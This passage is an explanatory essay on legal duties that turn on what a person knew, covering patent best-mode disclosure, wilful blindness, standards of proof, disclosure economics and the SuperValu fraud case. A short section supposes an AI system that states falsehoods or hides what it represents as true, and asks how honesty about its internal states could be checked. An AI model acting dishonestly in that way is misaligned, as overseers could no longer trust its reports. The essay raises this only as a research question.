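# How law enforces obligations that depend on an agent's private knowledge

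## Duties that depend on what someone knew

Most legal rules depend only on what people do. Lawyers call these rules strict because they apply whatever the person knew or believed. A driver who exceeds the speed limit, for example, breaks the law even without having looked at the speedometer. A knowledge-dependent duty is a legal duty whose breach depends on what the person knew, believed or intended at the time. For example, a seller who describes a cracked engine as sound commits fraud if the seller knows about the crack, but not if the seller sincerely believes the description. Such duties appear in patent law, insurance, company law and criminal law. They share the difficulty that the deciding fact is about someone's mind, which no court or regulator can inspect.

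A dispute over a small car part shows the difficulty. In the 1970s Phillip Rubright, the founder of Chemcast, designed a grommet for the carmaker Oldsmobile. The grommet was a plug for sealing a hole in a sheet-metal panel, with a soft base and a hard locking portion. Rubright's US patent application, filed in January 1976, suggested making the locking portion from a rigid castable material, such as polyurethane or polyvinyl chloride, with a hardness of at least 70 on the Shore A scale. Rubright used only one material, which a supplier, Reynosol, had spent 750 hours developing for Chemcast and sold as R-4467. Its hardness was about 75 on Shore D, a scale for much harder materials. The application gave neither the material's name nor its hardness.

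US law at the time obliged inventors to set out the "best mode", the best way of carrying out the invention that they themselves had in mind. When Chemcast sued a competitor, Arco Industries, for infringement, Arco answered that Rubright had kept the best recipe back. Arco won. In the Federal Circuit's *Chemcast Corporation v. Arco Industries Corporation* (1990), the judges of the court that hears US patent appeals upheld a ruling that the patent claim was invalid. (For patents subject to the later America Invents Act, such an omission no longer has that effect, as BlueIron IP's *Can a patent be invalidated for failure to disclose the best mode?* explains.)

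Suppose another inventor had filed an identical application after trying several plastics and forming no preference among them. That inventor would have hidden nothing and broken no rule. Chemcast pointed out that at least eight other suppliers could have made a satisfactory compound, so readers of the patent lost little. The judges considered this irrelevant because only Rubright's opinion of the best way to make the grommet mattered. Although readers could make a grommet from the patent, they could not make it in the way Rubright thought best.

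### The four parts of such a duty

Every duty that depends on knowledge has four parts. The trigger is what the person must know, how certain they must be, and when they must know it. The required act is to disclose the fact, refrain from some conduct, or correct an earlier statement. The proof requirement is who must convince the court about the person's state of mind, and to what standard. The sanction is what the person loses for breaching the duty.

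Rubright's duty arose from a preference, on the filing date, for one way of making the grommet. The duty was to describe that way well enough for a skilled manufacturer to follow it. The trial court made 47 findings of fact, at least 13 of them about what Rubright knew when the application was filed. The sanction was the loss of the patent claim, and with it the lawsuit.

Courts can apply different tests to different parts of a duty. A subjective test depends on what the person actually thought, while an objective test depends on what a reasonable person would have thought or done. The Federal Circuit called the trigger in Rubright's case "wholly subjective" and the adequacy of the description "largely" objective. Rubright therefore could not escape the trigger by arguing that a sensible inventor would have seen no difference between R-4467 and its rivals, or defend the wording by saying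 that he personally found it clear.

### Levels of knowledge

Lawmakers can set the trigger at several heights. The best-known American ladder comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practitioners, drafted in 1962. As Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains, its drafters wanted legislatures to drop words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, and to use four defined terms:

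- People act *purposely* when a result is their conscious object.
- They act *knowingly* when they are aware that a fact exists, or are practically certain that a result will follow.
- They act *recklessly* when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- They act *negligently* when they should be aware of such a risk and are not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies the requirement for a less culpable one, so acting on purpose is no defense to a charge of recklessness.

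Civil courts use looser terms, ranging from actual knowledge down to constructive knowledge, with wilful blindness just below actual knowledge. The facts of one patent dispute over deep fryers can illustrate every level. SEB, a French manufacturer, obtained a US patent in 1991 on a fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American company, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for US patents that its fryer might infringe, but didn't tell the lawyer about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter in August 1997, and Pentalpha began shipping that month. SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998. Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the suit in April, and Pentalpha went on to sell the fryer to two more American retailers.

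SEB then sued Pentalpha too, partly for inducing its customers to infringe. The statute on inducement did not mention knowledge. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), Justice Samuel Alito illustrated the gap with a used-car salesman who induces a customer to buy a damaged car. The salesman knows that he is selling a car, but that description leaves open whether he must also know about the damage. The Court relied on precedent to hold that someone who induces patent infringement must know that the acts he encourages infringe a patent. A rule that requires "knowledge" is incomplete until someone specifies what the person must know, which is easy to overlook.

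**Actual knowledge** is what the person was in fact aware of. Pentalpha had it, for practical purposes, from April 1998, when it heard about the lawsuit. Courts can read the phrase very literally. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), a former Intel employee sued over the management of retirement funds. The statute allowed six years to sue, but only three from the day the plaintiff had actual knowledge of the breach. Intel had sent Sulyma documents that revealed the investments, but Sulyma testified that he had not reviewed them. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* recounts the justices' holding that a plaintiff must in fact have become aware of the information, and that sending it is not enough. Benefits Law Advisor's *The Supreme Court Defines Actual Knowledge* (2020)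 explains that the three years run from that awareness, regardless of when the plaintiff ought to have known. On that reading, Pentalpha would not have had actual knowledge of SEB's patent if a copy had been lying in an unopened envelope on its desk.

**Wilful blindness** is strongly suspecting a fact and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. It mattered for the months before April 1998 because SEB had no direct evidence that anyone at Pentalpha had yet heard of its patent. The US Supreme Court set out two requirements, both subjective. The defendant must personally believe that the fact very probably exists and must deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The Court inferred the belief from Pentalpha's market research and its decision to copy a fryer that was selling well. It inferred the avoidance from two choices by Pentalpha's president, John Sham. He had the company copy a foreign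 model, although he held many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually carry no US patent markings. He also kept the copying from the lawyer, and Alito could imagine no motive for this except plausible deniability.

English judges were using the idea of wilful blindness by the 1860s, and an American judge in 1882 told a jury that a man may not close his eyes whenever he pleases and then plead that he saw nothing. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011), the fryer case was the first in which the Supreme Court let wilful blindness substitute for knowledge that a statute required. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also doubted the usual moral argument that the wilfully blind are as guilty as those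 who know, and questioned whether a lawyer who avoids finding out that a client is lying on the stand is as bad as one who arranges the lie. He added that a person may think infringement highly probable and still conclude that there is none. The *Model Penal Code* addresses this last concern, which the Court's test does not, by treating awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes that the fact does not exist. Unlike the Court's test, however, it does not require active avoidance.

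Suppose instead that Sham thinks somebody may well hold a patent on such a good fryer, gives the matter no further thought, and ships it. This is **recklessness**, because Sham takes a known risk but does nothing to avoid learning the truth. The lower court would have held Pentalpha liable on these facts, since it asked only whether the company had deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low because it required only a known risk rather than a high probability, and only indifference rather than active avoidance. The distinction is fine, and in practice much depends on whether a court sees a failure to ask as laziness or as a deliberate way to avoid knowing.

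**Constructive knowledge** is what the law treats a person as knowing because the person ought to have known it. Suppose Sham never thinks about patents, although any careful manufacturer copying a best-selling product would have checked for one. Sham would meet an objective test of knowledge but not a subjective one. The lower court had also used the phrase "knew or should have known", which covers constructive knowledge, but the Supreme Court's rule on inducement does not cover it.

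Finally, suppose that Sham tells the lawyer everything, and the lawyer searches diligently but does not find the patent. Although nobody is at fault, Pentalpha would still be liable for *direct* infringement if it sold the fryers in the United States itself, because that liability is strict and does not depend on what the seller knew. It would not be liable for inducing infringement, which requires actual knowledge or wilful blindness. In the actual case, the jury found against Pentalpha on both direct infringement and inducement.

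The law can also require more than knowledge before it holds someone liable. Cox Communications, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 notices of copyright infringement by its subscribers over two years and terminated 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded Sony and other rights holders $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed on March 25, 2026. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) reports that Cox's knowledge was not enough to make it liable for contributory infringement. The rights holders had to show that Cox intended its service to be used for infringement, either by encouraging infringement or by tailoring the service to it. Crouch (2026), in *Knowledge Isn’t Enough*, notes that Congress wrote a specific framework for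 contributory infringement into the patent statute but not into the copyright statute.

### Burden and standard of proof

A court usually has to decide without being sure what Sham or Rubright was thinking, although we have assumed so far that it can find out. Two rules govern how it decides.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It normally rests on the accuser, so SEB had to prove what Pentalpha knew, but lawmakers can shift it. Under the *Model Penal Code*, defendants who say they reasonably relied on an official statement of the law must prove that they did.

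The standard of proof determines how convinced the court must be. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Addington v. Texas* (1979) describes three. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, where more than money is at stake.

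Each standard divides the risk of error differently. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that the defendant knew. Let *a* be the harm of condemning someone who did not know, and *b* the harm of clearing someone who did. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a* for condemning and *pb* for clearing, so condemning does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). That threshold is one half, the preponderance standard, if the two errors are equally bad, and 90% if a wrongful condemnation is nine times worse. Courts do not assign probabilities to the two higher standards, and in *Addington* Chief Justice Warren Burger conceded that nobody had directly studied whether jurors grasp the differences. He suspected that they understand the middle standard least.

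American courts have mostly declined to raise or lower the standard of proof when the crucial fact is private. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives claimed overtime pay, and their employer had to prove that they fell under an exemption. The employees argued for the clear and convincing standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court unanimously rejected this and applied the preponderance standard, which is the default in civil cases. Exceptions come from statutes, the Constitution, or unusually coercive government action, such as taking away someone's citizenship. An accusation of dishonesty does not automatically raise the standard. *Addington* named fraud as a typical use of the clear and convincing standard, because a mistaken finding can damage a person's reputation, but the 2025 opinion lists securities fraud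 among the claims that need only a preponderance.

In *Addington*, Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely, and he argued that the state had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Court chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence, in part because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet the criminal standard. Burger wrote that criminal trials deal with "specific, knowable facts". Yet what a defendant knew or intended is an element of most serious crimes, and juries routinely find it beyond reasonable doubt. Lawyers evidently consider "did she know the bag held drugs?" much easier to answer than "is he ill and dangerous?", although both questions concern a person's mental state.

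### Why lawmakers accept the trouble

Strict rules are far easier to enforce, so knowledge-dependent duties need a justification. One is that the informed person is often the only possible source of the fact. The US patent office's manual for examiners, in *2165.03 Requirements for Rejection for Lack of Best Mode*, acknowledges that the information needed to catch an inventor like Rubright is "rarely accessible to the examiner". Unless Rubright volunteered the name R-4467, the patent office had no realistic way to learn it.

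A duty to disclose almost has to depend on knowledge, since nobody can reveal what they do not know. Reynosol treated the formula of R-4467 as a trade secret, and Rubright never learned it. The Federal Circuit therefore faulted him for leaving out the supplier and the trade name, which he knew, but not for leaving out the formula.

The other justification is fairness. Punishing people for facts they had no way of knowing strikes most of us as wrong. Apart from minor violations and offences that a legislature has plainly made strict, the *Model Penal Code* requires at least negligence for every material element of a crime, and it allows an honest mistake as a defence when the mistake rules out the required state of mind. The fairness argument has less force outside criminal law, as Kennedy pointed out in the fryer case, because patent law exists to promote invention and retribution has no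 place in it. Alito replied that promoting invention hardly requires protecting people who work to stay ignorant. Neither side had to explain why a diligent seller should still be liable for direct infringement, but patent law has long accepted that result, presumably because the patent holder's loss is the same whether or not the seller was diligent.

When a duty depends on what someone knew, people can gain by staying ignorant. Had Pentalpha told its lawyer the truth, it would probably have learned of the patent and been unable to plead ignorance. Wilful blindness and constructive knowledge are both attempts to remove that advantage, but wilful blindness works only where someone can prove the avoidance. Constructive knowledge covers more cases, but it also holds some people responsible who really did not know.

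### The same question about AI systems

People who want AI systems to be honest face a similar choice of rule. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) calls a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Truthfulness resembles a strict rule, because an examiner can compare the statement with the world. Honesty resembles a knowledge-dependent duty, because the examiner has to compare the statement with what the system represents as true, and researchers do not agree on what counts as a belief in such a system. A misinformed system may honestly state a falsehood, and a dishonest one may state a truth by accident. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that honesty is always attainable, even for a system with limited knowledge, while truthfulness may require knowledge the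 system lacks. This is the same fairness argument, though fairness to the speaker may not matter when the speaker is an AI system. Can developers use methods that have worked on inventors, company directors and insurance customers to specify a duty of honesty for an AI system's reports about its own internal states, and to check whether the system keeps it?

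## Why people with bad news can stay silent

The law would need no duties to disclose if people with private knowledge always volunteered it. Economists have worked out when self-interest alone would lead people to disclose, and the conditions are narrow. One is that everyone else knows the person has the knowledge, but in disputes like Pentalpha's, outsiders cannot see whether the person has it.

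### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers cannot see inside before they pay, but they know the seller has counted the apples, and they can count them after the sale and catch any lie. The seller may give the exact number, give a minimum, or say nothing. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by withholding the exact number.

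Economists call this process unravelling because it removes the reasons for silence one step at a time. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates it with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 report their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so anyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by reporting. Once those students report, the silent group averages 2.45, so everyone above 2.45 wants to report too, and so on down to 2.0. In general, no cut-off above the very bottom can last, because the average of the silent group below it must be lower than the cut-off, and a person just below the cut-off would therefore gain by speaking.

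The seller in Grossman's model has no reputation to protect and will never deal with the buyer again, so the temptation to mislead should be as strong as possible. Since even this seller reveals everything, Grossman concluded that a law against lying is enough where disclosure is free and buyers can check what they are told. Adding a duty to disclose could even do harm. US securities law requires a company issuing new stock to reveal every fact material to a purchaser. If something later goes wrong, buyers can sue, claim that the company left out a material fact, and search its records for evidence. Companies anticipate this and disclose enormous amounts, some of it irrelevant, leaving buyers to work out what matters.

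Grossman urged "extreme caution" in applying this conclusion where disclosure is costly. He also thought disclosure duties could be useful when buyers don't know what to ask. A house, for example, can have so many possible defects that it is easier for the seller to mention the one known defect than to confirm that everything else works.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever he holds back is bad, so his best reply is to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom acknowledged that this result requires buyers to be able to verify both claims about the product and the statement "I have reported everything I know." Demonstrating that an engine runs does not show that the seller has nothing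 more to tell. If buyers can take in only a few facts, the salesman in Milgrom's model reports the most favorable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported.

### Sellers who may not know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the company earns. He argued that they can do so because investors cannot be sure the manager knows anything. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, analyzed the same uncertainty. A manager who knows nothing cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one who knows nothing.

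A numerical example shows how much bad news stays hidden. Suppose an item's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect the item to be worth. The seller knows the quality with probability *p*. An informed seller can reveal it truthfully or stay silent, while an uninformed seller can only stay silent. Informed sellers reveal the quality if it is higher than *t*, the price a silent seller gets, and otherwise hide it.

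Buyers who meet a silent seller have to consider two groups:

- Ignorant sellers make up a fraction 1 − *p* of all sellers, and their items are worth 1/2 on average.
- Informed sellers who are hiding bad news make up a fraction *pt*, because a fraction *t* of the informed have items below the cut-off. Their items are worth *t*/2 on average.

The price after silence is the average over both groups:

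*S*(*t*) = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

An informed seller whose item is worth exactly *t* must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so *S*(*t*) = *t*. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

*pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

If half of all sellers are informed, the cut-off is 0.41, so informed sellers hide the worst 41% of items. If 90% are informed, the cut-off is 0.24. The cut-off falls to zero as *p* approaches 1, which restores the unravelling result. *S*(*t*) falls as *p* rises even if sellers keep the same cut-off, because a silent seller is more likely to be hiding something. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) derives the same effect in a more general model.

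Sellers with bad news can gain by staying silent even when buyers are rightly suspicious. When 90% of sellers know what their item is worth, about 32% of all sellers stay silent, and 68% of those are hiding bad news. Buyers take this into account and pay only 0.24 for a silent seller's item, but that is still more than the hidden items are worth. Sellers who do not know their item's value lose out, because their items are worth 0.5 on average and also sell for 0.24.

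Bad news from another source can prompt a silent seller to disclose. Suppose a seller knows that an item is worth 0.35 but stays silent because silent sellers are getting 0.41. If a critical press report then cuts that price to 0.30, the seller produces the evidence for 0.35. Jung and Kwon point out that a manager who responds to investors' fears in this way reveals that the company had been withholding information.

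Bad news also stays hidden when disclosure is costly, even if everyone knows that the seller is informed. If disclosure costs *c*, a seller at the cut-off *t* must get the same from disclosing, which yields *t* − *c*, as from staying silent, which yields *t*/2. So *t* = 2*c*, and a cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth of items hidden. The cost may come from producing proof or from competitors learning the information. For example, an inventor who names the best material in a patent, as Rubright should have done, also reveals it to rivals.

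Smith suggests that the costs of disclosure explain silence better where managers clearly have the information, as when companies black out parts of contracts they must file with the securities regulator. Ignorance is the more natural explanation for silence about something like a clinical trial, where outsiders do not know when the results will arrive.

### Fining informed silence

Suppose the law now requires informed sellers to speak. Let *F* be the expected fine for informed silence, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Assume that the money goes to the state and that courts never fine a seller who was truly ignorant. An informed seller who stays silent now receives *S*(*t*) − *F*, so the condition at the cut-off becomes *t* + *F* = *S*(*t*). Substituting the formula for *S*(*t*) and rearranging gives

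*pt*² + 2(1 − *p* + *pF*)*t* − (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*F*) = 0

With *p* = 0.5 and *F* = 0.2, this simplifies to *t*² + 2.4*t* − 0.6 = 0, and the cut-off is about 0.23. The fine nearly halves the range of quality that stays hidden. The table gives results for other values of *p*.

| Sellers who are informed | Cut-off without a fine | Silent sellers who are hiding bad news, without a fine | Cut-off with an expected fine of 0.2 |
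|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.01 |

To get full disclosure, the law must bring the cut-off down to zero. Setting *t* = 0 in the equation leaves (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*F*) = 0, so the expected fine *F* must be 0.5 for every *p* below 1. If every informed seller disclosed, buyers would know that silent sellers were ignorant and would pay them 0.5. A seller with a worthless item could then gain 0.5 by staying silent, and the expected fine has to cancel that gain. If courts catch only one informed silent seller in ten, the actual fine must be 5, five times the price of a perfect item.

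Sellers with bad news can stay silent partly because an effective duty makes buyers more trusting. In the example with *p* = 0.5, the fine raises the price after silence from 0.41 to 0.43, because fewer silent sellers are hiding anything. The higher price slightly increases the reward for those who still hide bad news.

If a court could not tell which silent sellers were informed, it might fine them all. The cut-off would be the same, because informed sellers care only about their own penalty, but ignorant sellers would be fined too. Lawmakers try to avoid this unfairness by making the duty depend on knowledge.

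How the law calculates the penalty matters as much as its size. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied damages that the seller pays to the buyer in proportion to the overpayment. If an informed seller's silence raises the price by 0.2 and expected damages are half of that, the seller still gains 0.1 by staying silent. As long as expected damages are less than the whole overpayment, the seller hides the same information at a given price as a seller who ignores the damages.

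But the price changes, because buyers know they may receive compensation and will pay more for a silent seller's item. Dye found that larger damages therefore lead to *less* disclosure over a wide range of conditions. In the example with *p* = 0.5, adding expected damages of half the overpayment raises the cut-off from 0.41 to 0.45. Sellers prefer to reveal bad news only when expected damages exceed the overpayment. This is a practical concern because, as Dye notes, investors in securities cases typically recover far less than they lost. Lawmakers can also encourage disclosure by reducing the penalty for people who come forward on their own, without raising the fine for silence.

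### Choosing not to find out

So far *p* has been fixed, but people often choose whether to learn something. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) examined how disclosure rules affect that choice. The effect depends on who learns the information and on whether it makes the item more valuable or only reveals its value sooner.

With *p* = 0.5 and no duty to disclose, an ignorant seller gets 0.41. An informed seller reveals good news and hides bad news, and gets 0.59 on average. Finding out is therefore worth about 0.17 to the seller, even though it doesn't improve the item and the gain comes at other people's expense. This is why Shavell concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information. A fully enforced duty to disclose removes the gain, since informed and ignorant sellers would both get 0.5 on average. Sellers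 would still have reason to investigate when the knowledge itself is useful, such as when finding a leak lets them repair it. Shavell therefore found mandatory disclosure desirable for sellers.

A duty to disclose can discourage buyers from gathering useful information. An oil company, for example, might survey farmland before making an offer. If it had to tell the farmer about any oil it found, the farmer would raise the price and the company could not recover the cost of the survey. The company would probably not survey the land, and the oil might stay in the ground. Shavell concluded that buyers may need to be allowed to stay silent so that they will gather information that benefits society.

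He favors disclosure duties for sellers, but his case is weaker because sellers often know something before they investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that mandatory disclosure gives the best outcome when buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not when the seller starts out knowing more. In that case, voluntary disclosure works better under certain conditions.

A duty to disclose could backfire by discouraging people from gathering information. Suppose the law requires homeowners to disclose survey reports but not suspicions. One owner has noticed a musty smell and expects a survey to put the house's quality at about 0.2. If buyers assume that owners without a report are ignorant of their house's quality, this owner can skip the survey and sell for 0.5. Commissioning one would lower the expected sale price by about 0.3, and the owner would also have to pay the surveyor.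 Pentalpha had a similar reason for not telling its lawyer that it had copied the fryer.

A duty to inquire deals with this by penalizing the failure to look. The homeowner who skips the survey would then also be in breach, and could not profit from ignorance. In the numerical example, such a duty raises *p*, the share of informed sellers. If *p* rises from 50% to 90%, the cut-off falls from 0.41 to 0.24 without a fine for silence, and from 0.23 to 0.09 with an expected fine of 0.2. A duty to inquire is also easier to enforce than a duty that depends only on belief, because a real search usually leaves letters, invoices and reports. British law imposes such a duty on businesses buying insurance.

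A duty to inquire makes people pay for searches that find nothing, and someone has to decide how much searching is enough. It also wouldn't solve the problem in the oil company's case, because the company might stop making offers if the law made it both survey the land and share the results.

### How people interpret silence

Unravelling also requires the audience to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a simple game. A sender held private information and could disclose it to a receiver, who otherwise had to act without it. The researchers also asked the players what they believed the other side would do. According to the theory, senders should have disclosed nearly everything.

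Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Their expectations about receivers were accurate on average, and those who withheld more did so largely because of what they expected receivers to do. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least when they did not get repeated feedback, so senders were right to think that silence would benefit them. A person who buys a house or an insurance policy every few years gets very little such feedback.

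Sellers can hide bad news even when buyers are only modestly gullible. Suppose every seller in the example is informed (*p* = 1), so that none would hide anything if buyers were fully skeptical. Let the price after silence be a weighted average of two estimates. The naive estimate, with weight *n*, is 1/2, the average value of all items. The skeptical estimate, with weight 1 − *n*, is *t*/2, the correct average for items whose sellers stay silent. Setting the price equal to *t* gives *t* = *n*/(1 + *n*). If *n* is 1/4, sellers hide the worst fifth of items, and buyers pay 0.2 for items worth 0.1 on average. An expected fine of *n*/2, here 0.125, would restore full disclosure.

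The models can also predict too much silence. Smith notes that company managers often announce bad news, and cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma which found that models of voluntary disclosure cannot account for how often they do. The models assume that managers care only about today's share price. But managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear that shareholders will sue them for keeping quiet. That fear depends on whether shareholders can later convince a court that the managers knew the bad news.

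## How courts prove what someone knew

A shareholder who sues a manager for staying silent has to show what the manager knew, and the manager can deny knowing it. Courts then turn to circumstantial evidence and look for things that a person would probably not have written, said or done without that knowledge.

### The usual evidence

Outright confessions are rare, but courts can use a party's own earlier words against it. The most useful evidence is often in private emails and memos, because the writers did not expect a judge to read them. In American civil cases, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath before trial, a process called discovery. Confidential conversations with lawyers are generally exempt, but a defendant who offers a lawyer's advice as proof of good faith usually has to reveal what it told the lawyer. Pentalpha's reassuring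 letter did little to show good faith once the court knew that the lawyer had not heard about the copying.

Motive alone is weak evidence of knowledge, since nearly every seller would like a higher price. Timing can be stronger evidence, because a warning that arrives before a false statement makes ignorance harder to believe. A later warning is little help, since the court must decide what the speaker knew when making the statement.

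Courts also treat false or shifting explanations as evidence of a person's state of mind. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a 57-year-old supervisor claimed that his employer had fired him because of his age. The employer said he had kept inaccurate attendance records, but he produced evidence that they were accurate. The Supreme Court held that jurors who disbelieved the employer could infer that it was covering up discrimination. Jurors did not have to draw that inference, since people also lie to hide incompetence or embarrassment.

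Most such evidence has an innocent explanation if a court looks at each item alone, so courts look at all of it together.

### SuperValu and the "usual and customary" price

A long dispute over drug prices tested how far a defendant's own emails can outweigh its denials. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, often pay a pharmacy no more than its "usual and customary" price for a drug. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023) recounts the whistleblowers' version of events. In 2006 Walmart began selling a month's supply of many drugs for $4, and the grocery chain SuperValu responded by matching competitors' prices for customers who asked. It automatically gave those customers the lower price on refills, but continued to report its higher retail prices to Medicare and Medicaid. In 2012, for 44 of its 50 best-selling drugs,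 most cash sales were at the discounted prices.

Two whistleblowers, Tracy Schutte and Michael Yarberry, sued in 2011 under the False Claims Act, an 1863 law that lets private people sue on the government's behalf. The Act covers anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim, which it defines as acting with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. This standard is easier to meet than the one in the fryer case, where recklessness was not enough.

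SuperValu argued that "usual and customary" was ambiguous and that a reasonable person could have taken it to mean the retail price. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, accepted this defense. It held that a company could not have acted knowingly if its conduct fit any objectively reasonable reading of the rule and no clear authority had ruled that reading out. It did not matter whether anyone at the company had believed that reading at the time. Under this approach, a company could knowingly overcharge the government and escape liability if its lawyers later thought of a reasonable interpretation.

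The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this in June 2023. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the test is subjective and depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. He imagined a driver who passes a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The sign is vague, but a police officer has told the driver that anything over 50 miles per hour is unreasonable, and the other cars are doing 48. If the same officer later stops the driver for speeding, the driver can't escape liability by arguing that somebody else might have thought 80 reasonable. Misreading the rule would still be a defense, but only if SuperValu had honestly misread it.

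SuperValu also argued that a wrong statement about the law cannot be fraud. Thomas answered that the company had reported its own prices, much as a plumber might falsely tell a homeowner that pipework meets the building code. It had not offered an opinion on what "usual and customary" means. The Court left open whether a company that is unaware of an obvious risk is also reckless under the Act.

The case then went back for trial, which began on February 11, 2025. The trial judge had already ruled that the price reports were false and material, so the jury had to decide whether SuperValu knew they were false and whether they had cost the government money. *Opinion and Order* (Myerscough, 2025) summarizes the evidence on knowledge. Every SuperValu executive who testified said that the company had matched prices since before 2001 and that they believed this did not affect its usual and customary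 price. The whistleblowers produced internal emails that described the company's approach as "stealthy" and in which executives acknowledged that treating price matching as routine would "affect the integrity" of the reported price. They also showed the jury reminders from pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen who handle drug claims for insurers, that the reported price must include any "competitor's matched price".

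The word "stealthy" alone would prove little, since a shop may keep a discount quiet to avoid giving it to everyone. The reminders make that explanation less convincing because SuperValu learned from them how the people receiving its reports understood the rule. The jury evidently believed the documents over the witnesses. According to Arnold & Porter's *No "Cause" for Concern* (2025), the jury deliberated for just over two hours and on March 5 found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims. But it also found that the whistleblowers had not proved that the government lost money, so SuperValu won. The company had argued that Medicare's drug payments are so complicated that a pharmacy's overcharge does not necessarily cost the government anything.

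The whistleblowers asked for a new trial on damages and for the civil penalties that the Act imposes for each false claim, arguing that these penalties do not require a loss. Some appeals courts agree, but the Seventh Circuit expressly left the question open in 2023, and its precedents require a plaintiff to prove causation of a loss. Myerscough therefore refused on October 31, 2025. Because jurors were free to disbelieve SuperValu's executives, she also rejected the company's argument that no reasonable jury could have found that it knew.

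Both sides appealed. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, which supports SuperValu, says the penalties at stake exceed $6 billion, on over a million claims to Illinois Medicaid. Law360's *7th Circ. Mulls FCA Penalties For SuperValu Without Damages* reports that one of the judges who heard the appeal in November 2026 called the potential penalties "mind-boggling". The appeal was still pending in early December, fifteen years after the whistleblowers sued.

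Under the subjective test, what a reasonable person would have thought still matters, but only as evidence of what the defendant thought. *The Verdict Is In* (Lindsay, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes how two lower courts have used such evidence. In one case, the government accused the helicopter maker Sikorsky of using a forbidden pricing arrangement. The judge let an expert testify that a typical government contractor would not have thought the arrangement was forbidden, because this made it more likely that Sikorsky's employees were telling the truth about their beliefs. In the other case, the drug company Forest Laboratories had asked the regulator to clarify a pricing rule. The judge said it would be "perverse" to treat this request as a sign of deliberate ignorance, so asking openly can give a company evidence of good faith.

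### Alleging knowledge before seeing the documents

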